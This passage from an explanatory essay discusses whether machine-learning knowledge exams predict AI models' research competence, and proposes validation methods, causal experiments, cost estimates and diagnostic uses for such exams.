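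This would be enough for somebody who only wants a better prediction, but it wouldn't show that the exam had measured knowledge of machine learning. The researchers could check by giving the same models an equally reliable chemistry exam. If that improves the prediction just as much, the improvement doesn't come from the machine-learning content of the first exam.

The index may also partly reflect model size. Kearns's method estimates size and capabilities separately while allowing for measurement error, and it predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that don't. The study could use a similar approach for openly available models, whose sizes are public.

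The fairest final test is to leave out one developer at a time, fit the formulas to the other developers' models, and predict the competence of the models left out. If an exam improves predictions only when the formula was fitted to other models from the same developer, it won't be much use when a new company releases its first model.

### Two experiments on causes

Experiments could show whether knowledge of machine learning makes a model better at research and engineering, which a correlation can't. It is also easier to increase their sample, because they compare versions of one model and researchers can run more attempts instead of finding more models. Nobody seems to have published either of the two experiments below in full.

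In the first experiment, researchers would take an openly available model and train one copy on machine-learning textbooks and practice questions, and a second copy on the same amount of chemistry material. The second copy is included in case extra training of any kind changes how well the model works as an agent. Both copies would then take the exam and attempt the practical tasks.

If the first copy did better on both the exam and the practical work, the knowledge would have helped. If only its exam score rose, developers could raise exam scores without making their models more useful, and a correlation found in older models might soon disappear. The experiment should also include a copy trained on the exam questions themselves, to reproduce the effect of contamination.

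Detecting a rise in practical success from 30% to 40% would take about 350 attempts with each copy, spread over many tasks. Using short tasks would make this feasible. If the experiment found no improvement, critics could still object that leading models don't acquire their knowledge through a brief period of extra training.

In the second experiment, researchers would find tasks that a model failed, then have it try them again with help. Bean's team recommends separately testing any knowledge that a task requires, so the researchers should first ask the model an exam question about each relevant fact.

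For the six-point drop, the help could be a page of background explaining that changes in data preparation can lower a model's score without causing an error. Stronger help could be an instruction to compare the data-preparation code from the two weeks.

| What lets the model succeed | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|
| The background page | Missing knowledge, which an exam could detect |
| Only the direct hint | The model had the knowledge but didn't use it |
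| Neither | Poor execution or judgment |

Some of the runs should include an irrelevant page instead of the background page. An agent that succeeds on 40% of attempts at a task will succeed on about 40% of its second attempts with no help, and without this comparison the researchers would credit those successes to the background page.

Epoch AI's runs in which the agent had the text of the missing paper resemble this experiment, but they covered only one problem. With a few hundred failures, researchers could estimate the share that a perfect exam score would have prevented. If that share were 10%, even the best possible exam of knowledge would miss the causes of most failures.

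### What it would cost

The exam would be cheap compared with the tasks. Having 20 models attempt 40 tasks would cost $320,000 at $400 per attempt, which is about what it cost to run o1 on one PaperBench paper. At $3,000 per attempt, the budget each agent had in the shadow evaluations, the total would be $2.4 million.

Paying people would add almost $1 million. Grading would take 3,200 hours if two experts each spent two hours on each of the 800 results. Human baselines would take another 3,200 hours if two people attempted each task and each attempt took a working week. That is more time than all the human attempts took in METR's original time-horizon study, where most tasks were much shorter. At an assumed $150 an hour, grading and baselines would cost $480,000 each, bringing the cheaper version of the proposed study to about $1.3 million.

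The researchers could save a lot on baselines, because the claim that higher-scoring models do better work only compares models with one another. They would need baselines to show that a high score means competence, but a random sample of ten tasks might be enough for a rough standard. Companies could also use their records of how long the original engineers took, though those engineers knew the project, so their times would set a much harder standard than an outsider's.

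A million dollars is a lot for a university group but little for a company that spends far more on a single training run. AI companies already have private tasks, expert staff and records of real work. They are more likely to be held back by concern that publishing the results would reveal their models' weaknesses, or that outsiders would distrust a study a company had run on itself. An independent group could reduce that distrust by choosing the tasks and registering the analysis in advance.

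### Would the results last?

A critic could object that the study would be out of date by the time it appeared. Developers release new models every few months, and a relation between exam scores and performance at work that held for one generation may not hold for the next.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether how models solve easy problems predicts their performance on hard ones. An AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used results from older models to convert its judgments into estimates of newer models' performance on hard problems. The method worked well on average. But with judges from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025. In maths and science, it did no better than a simple baseline in four of the ten half-year periods tested.

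The objection is strongest against validating an exam once and relying on it for years, and weaker against a study that keeps testing new models. Once the tasks and graders are in place, adding a model would cost about $16,000 in model use and take 160 hours of grading. The researchers could publish a prediction for each new model before testing it, and when the predictions began to fail, readers would know that the exam no longer predicted competence. The tasks would also become less useful as agents' developers saw them, so the researchers would have to replace some each year.

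Researchers could also measure how quickly the relation between exam scores and competence weakens by fitting it to the older half of the models and predicting the newer half. A relation that held both before and after reasoning models arrived would deserve more trust than one found in a single year. Major changes in how developers train models are usually public, so users would have some warning of when to stop relying on the old results.

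### Cheaper uses for an exam

An exam can reveal gaps in a model's knowledge even if it doesn't predict research ability. If a model fails most questions about tensor parallelism, an engineer can give it the documentation before asking it to debug a run that uses the technique. This use requires accurate marking and well-chosen questions, but no evidence that the total score predicts anything.

However, a gap between chapter scores is meaningful only if it is large or a second test confirms it. The 970-question textbook exam has about 18 questions for each of its 53 chapters. A model that knew 90% of the material in every chapter would still score 72% or lower in one or two of them by chance. Testing the model on 50 new questions about a low-scoring chapter would show, with little work, whether the gap is real.

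Saturated exams may also keep some value if testers save the full solutions, not just the scores. In the study of saturated benchmarks, comparing pairs of correct solutions cut the prediction error to about a fifth of the error with scores alone. Hiding the models' reasoning made the predictions much worse in coding, cybersecurity and science. Two models that both score 98% can therefore still show differences in how they reach their answers. However, the study predicted results on harder benchmark problems, not on open-ended research.
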